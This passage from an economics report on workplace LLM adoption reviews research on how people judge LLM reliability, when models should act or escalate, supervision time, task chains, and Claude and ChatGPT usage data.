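The early success of AI in chat, images and short pieces of code is weak evidence for the theory. Mistakes in these tasks were quick to spot, but they also did little harm, and firms would start with tasks where mistakes do little harm even if every task were equally hard to check.

Checking also depends less on human time than the theory assumes. For example, nobody had to read all of Alpöge and Claude's proof, because a computer could check each step. Most office work has no such checker, but a company that sends thousands of similar letters can estimate the error rate by checking a sample. That is enough to decide whether to use the LLM for those letters, though it does not show which ones are bad. Firms also rarely check everything their lawyers and accountants write, relying instead on reputation and on being able to sue. Catalini and colleagues expect companies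 to start selling AI work with similar guarantees.

### How people judge an LLM's reliability

Users in Gans's model either see an LLM's reliability perfectly or know only its average, whereas real people guess it from the answers they have seen. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studies how they do this. The researchers asked participants to predict whether an unnamed LLM would answer a question correctly, then showed them how it had answered a different question and let them revise the prediction. They collected 18,972 such responses, using questions from 79 kinds of task.

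For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing how an LLM answered one did not change people's prediction of whether it would answer the other correctly. When their predictions did change, a small language model could predict the changes from the text of the questions. By that model's estimates, people were more likely to revise after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%). Some of their inferences seemed reasonable but were wrong. For example, people who saw an LLM correctly work out a figure in an economics problem became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but it then got the arithmetic wrong.

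Such inferences can make a more capable LLM less useful. Suppose one LLM can do only arithmetic, and another can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but not basic calculus. A user may correctly conclude that the first is good only for arithmetic, ask it nothing else, and get only correct answers. If the same user assumes that the second can do all three and asks it equal numbers of questions of each kind, a third of its answers will be wrong.

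Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight LLMs. When trusting a wrong answer was no worse than rejecting a right one, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best, with a score of 0.57 out of 1. When users needed to be 99% sure, GPT-4 had the lowest score, but all eight scores lay between 0.379 and 0.392. The scores also came from simulated beliefs rather than from people using those LLMs. The result is a reason to take the problem seriously, but not strong evidence that more capable models are worse in high-stakes work.

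People misjudge LLMs partly because they expect tasks that are hard for people to be hard for LLMs too. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested this with 414 school math problems. ChatGPT solved 82% of them and the average person 67%, but ChatGPT did no better on the problems people found easy than on the ones they found hard. Participants still predicted that ChatGPT would do worse as problems became harder for people, though their predictions fell only about half as steeply as their predictions for another person. They also lowered their expectations of ChatGPT more after seeing it fail on a problem that was easy for people than on one that was hard.

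In a second experiment, participants decided 60 times whether to give a problem to a person or to an AI, and saw each time whether their choice succeeded. On easy problems, people succeeded 78% of the time and the AI 66%. On hard ones, people succeeded 23% of the time and the AI still 66%. The best policy was therefore to give easy problems to people and hard ones to the AI. At the end, 34% of participants chose the AI for everything when it had a name and a chatty style, compared with 15% when the experimenters presented it as a black box. The groups had fewer than 60 people each, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Choosing the AI for everything also reduced success only slightly. On ten easy and ten hard problems, it would solve 13.2 on average, compared with 14.4 for splitting the work.

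Dreyfuss and Raux explain the mistake with a model in which people think of ability as a single scale. Someone who sees the AI beat people at hard problems concludes that it also beats them at easy ones. In the model, such a person always ends up using the AI for everything or for nothing, even after long experience. An earlier paper, *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), likewise found that people expect an AI's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they are not.

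The same habit can drive people away from a good system. Dreyfuss and Raux showed about 900 current or expecting parents useless answers from a real parenting chatbot. A chatbot asked which car seat to buy might explain where in the car to install one, or it might recommend baby food. Both answers are useless, but only the first is a mistake a person might make. Among parents who saw mistakes of the first kind, 49% chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 39% of those who saw the second kind. Only 3.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second went on to use the chatbot, so the difference in actual use involves very few people.

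A later experiment, reported in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), found little sign of this pattern. The researchers showed 577 Americans ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams, of which one, three or five failed. The failures were on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and win 50 cents if it succeeded. Bids averaged 27 cents after one failure, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Failures on simple diagrams lowered bids by only about a cent more than failures on complex ones, a difference that could easily be chance.

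Anthis and colleagues suggest that people don't mind an odd pattern of failures as long as they can see it. Their participants saw the diagrams in order of difficulty and then read a summary, which made the pattern unusually clear. Office workers encounter an LLM's mistakes in no particular order and miss some of them, so Dreyfuss and Raux's results may still be the better guide to what happens at work.

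The bids also changed less than the failures justified. If participants had expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate they had seen, and had cared only about average winnings, they would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. Part of the gap may come from participants doubting their own instructions, since they had to describe the diagram to the tool.

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) measured such slow learning directly in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*. They had 240 people do ten rounds each of checking grammar, planning a trip and answering questions about pictures. In each round, participants answered themselves or let a simulated AI answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated the AI's chance of being right next time. The AI was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures.

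People revised their estimates of the AI's accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have according to probability theory. Suppose someone believes the AI is right 60% of the time, and holds that belief as firmly as if they had seen ten of its answers. One wrong answer should lower the estimate to about 55%, but typical participants would lower it only to about 57%. Participants' estimates strongly predicted whether they delegated. Confidence in their own ability made them less likely to delegate, even when their opinion of the AI was the same.

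Opinions also carried over between tasks. Someone whose estimate was ten points higher at the end of one task began the next with an estimate about three points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat this as an error because the tasks were unrelated. That seems too strict, since an LLM that is good at one kind of work is often good at another, and a sensible user with no other information would carry over part of their estimate. In this experiment, though, doing so would have misled someone who moved from pictures to grammar.

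Participants saw the right answer after every round, which few employees do. An employee who sends a letter written by an LLM may hear nothing for months and never learn whether a different letter would have worked better. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models workers whose wrong beliefs about an AI persist despite repeated use. Those who overrate the AI put in less effort and check its work less, so they are less likely to discover their mistake.

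### When the LLM decides whether to pass a case on

A firm could avoid relying on the employee's judgment by letting the LLM handle the letters it is sure about and pass on the rest. The LLM should act when its chance of being right is at least

1 − (cost of passing the case on) / (cost of a mistake)

If the employee's reply costs $15 and a mistake costs $60, the threshold is 75%. If a mistake costs $400, it is about 96%.

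DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, tested whether LLMs follow such a rule. They gave cases from records of human decisions to eight models, two from each of four families. The models predicted whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would find a comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would prefer. Each case came with a hint and a statement of its accuracy. The model then chose whether to act on its prediction or pass the case to a person.

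All eight models passed fewer cases on when the stated accuracy was higher, but the accuracy they required before acting varied widely. GPT-5-mini was as likely to act as to pass the case on when accuracy was 53%, while the smaller GPT-5-nano reached that point at 91%. Two models had fitted thresholds above 100%, so they would usually pass a case on even at a stated accuracy of 100%. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold.

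The models also estimated their own accuracy poorly. Without the hint, their choices implied an expected accuracy of 76% to 97%, depending on the model, while their actual accuracy averaged 75% to 80%. They were overconfident in 66% of the comparisons. GPT-5-mini underestimated its accuracy by as much as 38 percentage points on some cases and overestimated it by up to 27 on others, and these errors offset each other enough that it looked well calibrated on average.

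These differences could be expensive. Suppose an LLM has an 80% chance of getting a letter right, and passing the letter on costs $15. If a mistake costs $60, acting costs $12 on average, so a model as cautious as GPT-5-nano wastes $3 by passing it on. If a mistake costs $400, acting costs $80 on average, so a model as bold as GPT-5-mini wastes $65 by acting. No fixed threshold suits both letters, so a firm has to tell the model what mistakes cost.

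Telling a model how bad a mistake would be does not always improve its choices much. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, that a mistake was four times as bad as passing the case on, its share of correct choices rose only from 62% to 64%. When they also let it reason at length before answering, the share rose to 79%. The same two changes raised GPT-5-mini's share from 65% to 87%.

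Training on worked examples of the cost calculation helped even more. Qwen3.5-9B then made almost no mistakes, even on the film cases, which were not in its training. It had learned to use a reliability estimate, but it still had no good way to produce one. Without the hint, it made up an accuracy figure, usually too high, and its share of correct choices on two of the tasks fell to about 84%.

The thresholds are probably out of date, because developers have since released much stronger models. The tests also involved only two-way choices, and counted a prediction as right if it matched what people had decided or done. But nothing in the results suggests that a firm can infer a new model's threshold from the old one's, so it should test each version on past cases before letting it choose. After that, the firm has to keep checking a sample of the letters the LLM sends, because the employee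 sees only the ones it passes on and would miss any bad ones it sends.

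## Explanations of adoption that need no uncertainty

An employee who knew exactly how good every LLM draft would be might still write most letters alone. Using the LLM could take time the employee needs for other work. It could cost more than the work it replaces, once the firm counts expenses beyond the subscription. Or the letter could come between two tasks that the LLM does badly. Each explanation has its own recent model, and none of these models includes uncertainty about the best method, the difficulty of the task or the reliability of the LLM.

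### The worker's own hours

*The Directions of Technical Change* (Koren, Bárány and Wohak, 2026) treats an AI tool as a coworker who needs supervision. The worker has to spend part of the working day giving the tool instructions and reviewing its output, which leaves less time for everything else. In the model, the tool costs no money and the worker knows exactly what it can do.

Suppose the complaints employee has two tasks, writing letters and calling customers. A day spent on only one of them produces 10 letters or 10 calls. A mixed day gets more done, because the employee can write in the gaps between calls. The possible combinations satisfy

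letters² + calls² = 100

so one possible day is 6 letters and 8 calls. Suppose also that the value of the day is proportional to letters^0.36 × calls^0.64, which makes each extra letter worth less as letters pile up. The best day is then 6 letters and 8 calls, and we can scale its value to $100.

The model depends on each task's shadow price, which is what a little more of that task would be worth to this worker in this job. On the employee's usual day, one more letter would be worth $6 and one more call $8. A task's shadow price is high when the job needs the task and the worker finds it hard to do, so it can differ between two people with the same job, or for the same person in two jobs.

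Write p₁ and p₂ for the shadow prices, x₁ and x₂ for what the worker usually produces, and y₁ and y₂ for what the AI would produce if the worker spent the whole day supervising it. The AI is worth using when

p₁y₁ + p₂y₂ > p₁x₁ + p₂x₂

Suppose an LLM can write letters but not make calls. If the employee spent a full day supervising it, it would write 12 letters, more than the 10 the employee could write at most. But 12 letters at $6 each are worth $72, and the employee's usual day is worth $100, so the employee should not use the LLM.

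This is because the employee can write the six letters in the time it takes to make two calls. Supervising the LLM while it writes them would take half a day and leave time for only five calls.

The LLM becomes worth using at the entry threshold of $100/$6, or about 16.7 letters a day. Above it, the employee uses the LLM for some letters but not all.

| Letters per full day of supervision | Share of day spent supervising | Letters by LLM | Letters by employee | Calls | Value of the day |
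|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0% | 0 | 6 | 8 | $100 |
| 20 | 15% | 2.9 | 4.3 | 7.4 | $101.50 |
| 30 | 28% | 8.4 | 2.4 | 6.8 | $111.20 |

Use rises quickly once the LLM passes the threshold. When the LLM improves by 20%, from 16.7 letters a day to 20, its share of the letters rises from zero to 41%. The benefit grows much more slowly. At 20 letters a day, the LLM is twice as fast as the employee but adds only 1.5% to the value of the day.

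The employee never spends the whole day supervising this LLM, because the job also requires calls. With a tool that does both tasks, the employee could supervise all day. If the tool makes one call for every two letters, it is worth using if a full day of supervision yields more than 10 letters and 5 calls, and worth using all day if that yield reaches about 13.3 letters and 6.6 calls. For yields in between, the employee should spend part of the day supervising the tool and the rest working alone.

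Koren and colleagues also show that the range of tools a worker would adopt widens most with the first small improvements beyond the minimum useful capability. They suggest this could explain sudden waves of adoption. A tool's mix of tasks can be drawn as a direction on a graph with letters on one axis and calls on the other. The ideal direction matches the shadow prices, with three letters for every four calls. A tool that is 1% more capable than the minimum is worth using if its direction is within 8 degrees of the ideal. At 4% above the minimum, the limit is 16 degrees, so the first 1% widens the limit as much as the next 3%.

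That explanation works less well for jobs with many tasks. If possible tools are spread evenly over all mixes of tasks, the share of tools worth using grows with the square root of the excess capability when a job has two tasks, so it rises quickly at first. With three tasks the share grows in direct proportion, and with five it grows with the square, so it rises slowly at first. It starts more slowly still with more tasks, and O\*NET lists about 19 per occupation. The quick rise in the table, where one tool improves at one task, does not depend on the number of tasks.

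They argue that each additional tool faces a higher threshold for adoption, since the worker's time is already better used. This is true if the shadow prices stay the same, but adopting one tool changes them and can lower the threshold for another. Without an LLM, the employee would adopt a tool for making calls if it made more than 12.5 in a day of supervision. With the LLM from the last row of the table, letters are plentiful and calls are scarce, so the threshold falls to 10.6.

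Koren and colleagues offer no data of their own, and the evidence on supervision time is mixed. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) found that among workers who had used generative AI in the week before a survey, working time fell by an average of 3.8%, about half saved almost nothing, and a small group worked longer. It attributes the longer hours to learning the tool, writing prompts and coordinating with others. The middle row of the table predicts small savings, but people would also save little time if they used a very efficient tool for only a few minutes a week.

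*Counting the Bandages* (2026) derives a limit on how much faster an LLM can make a worker. However good the draft, the limit is the time the task takes by hand divided by the time the worker spends giving instructions, waiting and checking. With figures from GDPval, a set of professional tasks that OpenAI uses to test models, the limit for GPT-5 is a factor of 3.6. A letter that takes an employee an hour by hand could not take less than about 17 minutes with GPT-5.

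Software engineers report less of a burden from supervising AI. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) followed engineers over time and predicted that they would report more hours of testing and review. They reported spending more time only on reviewing code, and the increase was modest. More of them said that their testing time had fallen than said it had risen. The study suggests that engineers may not count reading and accepting an AI's suggestions as review, in which case surveys will understate how much time they spend supervising AI.

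Supervision time probably also depends on uncertainty. The employee spends some of it telling the LLM what the salesperson promised, which is context the LLM lacks, and some of it checking the draft, which would be pointless if the employee knew the draft was right. In *Counting the Bandages*, a sensible worker spends less time checking as the expected error rate falls, and stops checking below a certain rate. The model of Koren and colleagues takes total supervision time as given, so it can describe a worker who avoids the LLM because checking is slow, but it cannot explain why that worker needs to check.

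### Pay, productivity and the cost of use

Supervision is one of several costs of using AI. *Beyond Exposure* (Lindenlaub, Oh and colleagues, 2026) estimates the total cost and compares it with what workers produce for their pay. Its condition for adoption is the cost rule rearranged, m/r > h/w, where r now includes every cost of using the AI. Exposure ratings cover only m, the AI's productivity.

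Lindenlaub and colleagues linked DiWaBe, a representative survey of employees in Germany, to information about the workers and their workplaces. They first found that the AI use workers reported was only weakly related to well-known exposure ratings. They then estimated the parts of the rule task by task, in three steps.

1. They estimated how productive workers are relative to their pay, which gives h/w.
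2. They converted exposure ratings into AI productivity, which gives m.
3. They worked backward from the tasks for which people had adopted AI to the cost of using it, which gives r.

The resulting index accounts for almost 60% of the variation in AI adoption across occupations, compared with 14% for a model using exposure alone. For a single predictor, these figures correspond to correlations of about 0.77 and 0.37. The two approaches give substantially different predictions for about 30% of workers.

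The third step makes the 60% less impressive than it looks. Suppose employees who answer complaints, at a cost of $15 per reply, don't use an LLM that can write 40 replies an hour. This fits the rule only if an hour with the LLM costs at least $600. The method would therefore set the task's user cost at $600 or more and correctly predict that these employees don't use the LLM, but that prediction would come from the same adoption data used to test it.

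How much this inflates the fit depends on how freely the costs can vary. With a separate cost for every occupation, the model could match every adoption rate perfectly without explaining any of them. Lindenlaub and colleagues instead infer costs for tasks, which restricts the model because occupations that share a task must share its cost. But many task costs can still fit much of the variation in adoption by chance. If adoption rates in 100 occupations were pure noise, a regression with 30 freely estimated costs would account for about 30% of the variation on average. A better test is to infer the costs from one group of occupations and use them to predict adoption in another, or to infer them from one year and predict adoption in the next.

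The 14% also depends on the choice of exposure rating. In *Who Adopts AI?*, Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues (2026) found that ratings differ substantially in how well they predict adoption, with those based on AI's benchmark performance doing better than those based on patents or focused on LLMs. A better rating could narrow the gap between the two models. The weak link between exposure and use is the more reliable of Lindenlaub and colleagues' findings, because it doesn't depend on inferred costs.

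Even if the index predicts well, uncertainty may still matter, because an inferred cost includes everything that keeps people from using AI. In the earlier example with $100 at stake, the employee kept the task because the LLM's worse information cost $20 a reply, slightly more than the $19 the LLM saved. Someone who saw only that the employee kept the task, and assumed that both replies were equally good, would conclude that the LLM cost at least $20 to use. The same figure would also include the effects of supervision, company bans and unfamiliarity.

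Comparing a machine's cost with a wage makes sense when a firm is deciding, because it pays both. But according to *Digital Transformation and the Changing World of Work (DiWaBe 2.0)*, a report on the survey's 2024 round of about 9,800 employees, more than half of employees in Germany use AI at work, most of them informally. An employee who opens a chatbot without being told to benefits by saving effort or time, not by lowering the firm's wage bill, so their choice looks more like the one in Koren and colleagues' model.

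The adoption rate in the same survey depends on how adoption is defined. *Low Barriers, High Stakes* (2026) reports that 64% of employees use AI tools but only 20% use them frequently, so an index that predicts who has ever used AI may not predict who relies on it. The figures cover AI tools in general, so they are only indirect evidence about LLMs.

### Chains of steps

In both models so far, the AI's usefulness for a letter depends on the letter, the worker and the job. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) adds the order of the work. It divides production into steps, each small enough for a person or an AI to do on its own. When an AI does several steps in a row, called a chain, the worker gives instructions once and checks only the final result.

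Their main example has three steps, which could be the parts of a reply to a customer. This report adds the office setting but uses their minutes and success rates.

| Step | Minutes by hand | Minutes to instruct the AI and check one attempt | AI's success rate | Expected minutes with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read and summarize the customer's file | **25** | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| Choose the offer | **6** | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
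| Write the letter | 8 | 4 | 90% | **4.4** |

The worker retries until an attempt succeeds, so the expected time is the time per attempt divided by the success rate. If each step is considered separately, the worker should do the first two and the AI should do the third, for a total of 35.4 minutes.

If the AI does all three, the employee checks only the letter, which takes four minutes per attempt. An attempt succeeds when all three steps do, so the expected time is

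4 / (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9) = 15.6 minutes

The AI now chooses the offer, although the employee could do that step in about half the time. If the employee took the step back, they would have to check the AI's summary of the file separately, which takes as long as reading the file. The AI is weak at choosing the offer, but that step comes between two it does reliably. Assigning this step to the AI breaks the standard rule that each task goes to whoever does it more cheaply.

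The saving depends on two generous assumptions. The first is that the employee can catch every mistake in a four-minute check of the letter, including a bad offer based on a misread file. If the check caught only half of the failed attempts and the employee sent the rest, 59% of the letters sent would be wrong. The second is that every new attempt has the same chance of success as the last. If the AI instead always chose the right offer for 30% of complaints and never did for the others, the employee should try the chain once and return to the step-by-step method if it fails. That would take about 30 minutes on average, so the chain would save 5 minutes instead of 20. The model can therefore leave out uncertainty about which letters are hard only because it assumes that a retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt.

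The order of the steps also affects whether the employee uses AI. Suppose the AI does two steps fairly well, with a 70% success rate, and two others badly, like choosing the offer. Each of the good steps takes 8 minutes by hand or 6 minutes per AI attempt. If good and bad steps alternate, no chain is worth forming, and the employee does everything by hand in 28 minutes. If the two good steps are next to each other, the AI can do both with a single check, which reduces the total to 24.2 minutes. The employee then uses AI for half the steps instead of none, although an exposure rating would be the same for both jobs.

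Chains also produce take-offs, in which time savings accelerate once the AI is good enough to do several steps in a row. Demirer and colleagues consider a job made up of just the last two steps in the table. If the AI's success rate on the letter is α, its rate on the offer is α¹¹. As α rises from 0.5 to 0.92, the expected time falls only from 14 minutes to about 10.3, because the AI writes only the letter. Above 0.92 the AI should do both steps, and the time falls to 4 minutes as α reaches 1, so this last improvement saves more time than the whole rise from 0.5 to 0.92.

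Demirer and colleagues looked for signs of chains in records of how people use Claude. Researchers at Anthropic had already matched conversations to O\*NET tasks, and Demirer and colleagues treated each task as a step. They counted a step as done by AI if people used Claude for it, which was true of about 13% of steps. O\*NET does not record the order in which people do their tasks, so the team used GPT-5-mini to put each occupation's tasks in the most sensible order.

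The first test was whether the steps done by AI occur in runs. The average run was 1.45 steps long, clearly longer than in 1,000 random reorderings of the tasks. But an average of 1.45 means that more than half of the runs were single steps, which are not really chains. Runs would also appear without any saving from chaining if similar tasks tend to be next to each other. For instance, a paralegal's research and drafting both suit an LLM and would probably be adjacent in any list.

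To deal with that problem, the second test compared similar steps in different occupations. AI was 11 percentage points more likely to do a step if it also did the step next to it. Limiting the comparison to related occupations or to the same detailed activity reduced the difference to between 4 and 6 points, which is still large compared with the overall rate of 13%. Steps two places away mattered much less, and the pattern was weaker when the team shuffled the task order. This is the best evidence for the model, because a general preference for AI in some occupations would not make the nearest step matter most.

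The third test was whether occupations with scattered exposed steps use AI for fewer of them. The February 2026 version of the paper reported that they do. In the later version, with 872 occupations, the estimated effect is close to zero and too imprecise to rule out a modest one. The team then examined a catalog of 525 business processes, such as procurement and after-sales service, in which practitioners had recorded the real order of the steps. When the exposed steps in a process were one standard deviation more scattered, the share done by AI was 0.26 to 0.35 standard deviations lower.

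Demirer and colleagues take this to mean that the effect appears where the order is measured well. That is plausible, but the second sample has a weakness that the first lacks. To find out which steps in the catalog people use Claude for, the team matched each step to the O\*NET task with the most similar wording. The matching labeled only 4% of the steps as done by AI. It may also have given neighboring steps the same label because their wording was similar, which would create some clustering by itself.

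A more basic limitation of all three tests is that the people recorded using Claude for one step and for the next may be different people at different firms. In the model, a chain is a single request from one worker who never looks at the intermediate results. The users of one company's chatbot also don't represent the workforce. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, changed only the AI platform behind a measure of exposure and found that an estimated effect on employment changed by a factor of 1.9. Demirer and colleagues describe their results as associations, not causal effects.

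### Where the predictions agree and differ

Several facts that look like evidence for uncertainty fit these accounts equally well. For example, people use LLMs more for tasks they themselves do badly. Suppose a colleague of the complaints employee could write only 5 letters in a full day and usually manages 3 letters and 8 calls. By the formula above, the colleague's day is worth about $78 and an extra letter about $9.35. The entry threshold is therefore 8.3 letters a day, half the employee's, so the LLM that writes 12 is worth using. Cunningham's model makes the same prediction because a novice knows fewer answers, whereas this colleague may know every answer and simply write slowly.

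Partial use and sudden growth in use also fit more than one account. An employee who lets the LLM write a third of the letters might be choosing the ones where it is reliable, or might find that supervising it on the rest isn't worthwhile. A jump in use after a new release could come from crossing Koren and colleagues' entry threshold, from a chain becoming worthwhile, or from the average error falling below what users tolerate.

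The predictions differ when something changes other than speed or cost.

| What changes | Uncertainty about the task or the LLM | Supervision time | Pay and productivity | Chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The worker gets better at the task | Less use | Less use | Less use, unless pay keeps up | Less use |
| The value of all the work doubles | Favors the better-informed side or consultation | No change | No change | No change |
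| The worker learns how often the LLM is wrong | More or less use | No change | No change | No change |
| The LLM takes over the step before | More use if it gains context | More or less use | No change | More use |

The second row offers a fairly clean test. In Koren and colleagues' model, doubling the value of every letter and call doubles both sides of the condition, so the threshold stays at 16.7 letters. In the target model, the same change can lead the worker to stop giving the task to the LLM. People who use AI agents describe behavior closer to the target model. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports interviews with users who adjusted how closely they watched the AI according to the stakes and their confidence in it. For important tasks, one said, "I will not directly use the output the AI gives me." They also saw less point in checking after repeated success, which suggests they were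 learning about the AI's reliability.

The same interviews give some support to the supervision account, since users who were short of time concentrated on finishing the task and paid less attention to how the AI had done it. But in Koren and colleagues' model, the length of the working day cancels out of the condition, so a busy worker should use the AI for the same share of the day as anyone else. The interviews suggest that busy people supervise less, which the model does not allow. One participant also mentioned the fear of falling behind others who use AI, a motive that none of these models includes.

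The last row of the table is a weaker test than Demirer and colleagues' results might suggest. An LLM that has just summarized a customer's file has the context it needs to choose an offer, so it is less uncertain about the offer. That alone would lead employees to hand neighboring steps to the LLM together, even if they checked every step. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving the LLM the file in advance and testing whether employees are still more likely to let it choose the offer when it has also summarized the file.

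The accounts also disagree about particular occupations. Koren and colleagues expect adoption to be fast in flexible jobs such as consulting and journalism, where workers can easily shift time between tasks, and slow in medicine and law, where skills are specialized and requirements are exact. Cunningham expects doctors to use LLMs heavily. Both could be right if doctors often ask LLMs for information but rarely let them complete a task, so a test would have to count these two uses separately.

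Some of these accounts explain differences between people in the same occupation better than others do. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, surveyed a representative sample of US workers and found that in most occupations, and for most tasks, fewer than half of workers use generative AI. An index with one value per occupation cannot explain which workers use it, and neither can the order of the steps if everyone in the occupation works in the same order. Koren and colleagues can point to differences in skill, like those between the employee and the slower colleague. In the uncertainty models, two equally skilled people may also differ because they have seen the LLM succeed and fail on different letters, and so disagree about whether to trust it with the next one.

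## What the records of LLM use show

To test these accounts, researchers need to know which tasks people bring to LLMs, and whether they delegate those tasks or consult the LLM about them. Companies that sell LLMs can analyze what their users type, but they usually don't know what jobs those users have or what they do with the answers. Surveys can include people who never use an LLM, but they depend on what workers and managers remember and choose to report. Company records and surveys often differ on which tasks people use LLMs for, largely because they count different things.

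### Conversations with Claude

Anthropic publishes the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports that sorts conversations with Claude into O\*NET tasks. The first report, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025), analyzed over four million conversations from Claude.ai. An automated system compares each conversation with the O\*NET task descriptions and picks the closest one. Software development and writing made up nearly half of the use. In about 36% of occupations, people used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks, but this doesn't show how many workers in those occupations used it.

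*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that use of Claude.ai was still concentrated on a small share of tasks in November 2025. Of more than 3,000 different tasks, the ten most common accounted for 24% of conversations, including 6% for fixing errors in software. Computer and mathematical tasks made up 34% of conversations, down from 40% in March 2025.

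The index also sorts conversations by how the user and Claude divide the work. A conversation counts as automation if the user gives an instruction, such as "translate this document", and then adds little or only sends back corrections. It counts as augmentation if the user learns something, works through the task with Claude or gets feedback on their own work.

These categories resemble delegation and consultation, but the records don't cover what the worker does after the conversation. If the complaints employee tells Claude to summarize the law and then writes the reply alone, the index would probably count this consultation as automation. If the employee instead works through six drafts with Claude and sends the last one unchanged, the index would probably count the conversation as augmentation, even though Claude wrote the letter.

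Handa and colleagues classified 43% of conversations as automation and 57% as augmentation. Appel and colleagues, who left about 3% of conversations in neither category, classified 41% as automation in January 2025, 49% in August and 45% in November. They suggest that new features, such as creating files and remembering earlier conversations, may have encouraged people to collaborate more in the autumn.

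The drop could also have happened without anyone changing how they work. Suppose that of every 100 conversations in August, 49 were automation and 47 were augmentation, and eight of the automated ones then moved to a different product. Automation would fall to 45% of the remaining 92 conversations, and augmentation would rise to 51%, almost exactly the figures for November. There is no direct evidence that this happened, but because it could have, a change of a few points is weak evidence about whether people trust an LLM more or less than before.

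In September 2025, Anthropic extended the index to businesses that connect their own software to Claude through an API. Anthropic classified 77% of this use in August 2025 as automation. But programs rarely send a follow-up to Claude's answer, so most of their requests will look automated. If the phone company's software sent every complaint to Claude and queued the drafts for employees, the index would record automation even if the employees rewrote every draft.

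For the January 2026 report, Anthropic had Claude answer a standard set of questions about each conversation from November 2025. The questions covered the task's complexity, the skills involved, Claude's autonomy, whether Claude succeeded, and whether the conversation was for work, education or personal use. Appel and colleagues found that Claude succeeded at most tasks but did worse on those that would take a person longer. The education level of its answers tended to match that of the user's prompt, and the tasks people brought required more education than the average task in the economy.

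The success measure is the weakest of these, because Claude rated its own success from the conversation alone. A conversation might show that a program failed if the user came back to complain, but it would not show whether a customer accepted an offer or sued. Success rates are also likely to be higher for the tasks people bring to Claude than they would be for the tasks they don't.

Anthropic's (2026) newest report, released in June, samples conversations continuously instead of for a week at a time. It also records what each conversation produced. Work conversations most often produced documents and reports (20%), followed by explanations (9%) and draft e-mails (7%). A user who asks for an explanation is probably consulting the model, but a document or report could be something the user sends on unread or uses only for ideas.

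The June report rates Claude's autonomy on a scale from 1 to 5, but gives no new overall split between automation and augmentation. Average autonomy was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code, a version of Claude built for programming that can work through long tasks by itself, than in ordinary chats and Cowork, Anthropic's tool for office tasks. About two-thirds of the difference arose because people delegated more when asking for the same kinds of output. For example, when the output was a blog post or article, the median chat or Cowork conversation had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had a single human prompt. Claude Code doesn't necessarily cause the extra delegation, since people who want to delegate may choose it for that reason. Either way, measuring delegation from chats alone would miss much of it.

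### Messages to ChatGPT

In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), written before Cunningham developed his model, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues sorted messages by what the user wanted. In "asking" messages, the user wants information or advice. In "doing" messages, the user wants ChatGPT to produce something or carry out a task. "Expressing" messages share views or feelings without requesting anything. According to a summary of the study, *How People Are Using ChatGPT* (2025), 49% of messages were asking, 40% were doing and 11% were expressing.

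Asking is close to consultation, and doing is closer to delegation, but the ChatGPT study classifies single messages. If the complaints employee asks what a law requires, requests a letter and then requests a shorter one, the study counts one asking message and two doing messages, while the Anthropic index would count one conversation. The two companies' percentages are therefore not comparable, even where the categories sound alike.

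Chatterji and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT creates economic value largely by supporting decisions, especially in knowledge-intensive jobs. They inferred this from what people ask for and did not measure the value of the answers. Only about 30% of the messages were related to work, so the high share of asking mostly reflects use outside work.

Newer data weaken the case for decision support as the main use at work. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (August 2026) reported that "doing" dominates at work and is more than twice as common there as outside work, where "asking" is still the largest category. But decision support could be the main source of value, since one good piece of legal advice may be worth more than ten edited e-mails.

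OpenAI now updates these figures regularly. Its *Signals individual data*, updated on October 26, 2026, covers messages up to September 2026. It includes only accounts that individuals manage, and leaves out company accounts and Codex, OpenAI's tool for handing longer tasks to AI agents. OpenAI says the data therefore probably underrepresent business and technical use.

The missing part is large. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*, Codex generated 64% of the tokens (the small pieces of text that LLMs process) that business customers got from Codex and ChatGPT combined in June 2026. These customers used ChatGPT most often for writing, while nearly 75% of messages to agents were for coding or for operating computer systems or other agents.

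But agents account for a larger share of tokens than of tasks, because an agent that works for an hour produces far more text than a chatbot answering a question. If a typical agent task takes 20 times as many tokens as a typical chat task, 64% of the tokens would correspond to about 8% of the tasks.

### What workers report

Bick and colleagues avoid some of these problems by surveying workers. They pooled four rounds of a US survey conducted between August 2025 and May 2026, each with about 5,000 adults aged 18 to 64. After workers named their occupation, the survey showed them the ten most important O\*NET activities for that occupation and asked which ones they do, and for which of those they regularly use generative AI. The adoption rate for each task is the share of people doing the task who regularly use AI for it.

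In May 2026, 45% of workers said they used generative AI for their job. Over the survey's four rounds, more than 80% of occupations and more than 40% of tasks had an adoption rate of at least 20%, with common occupations and tasks given more weight. Only 2.8% of tasks had a rate above 50%. The highest was 61%, for reading documents to gather technical information. In about 40% of occupations, however, more than half of workers used AI for some part of their job. The rate was 80% for chief executives and 30% for customer service representatives, who are the closest match to the complaints employee.

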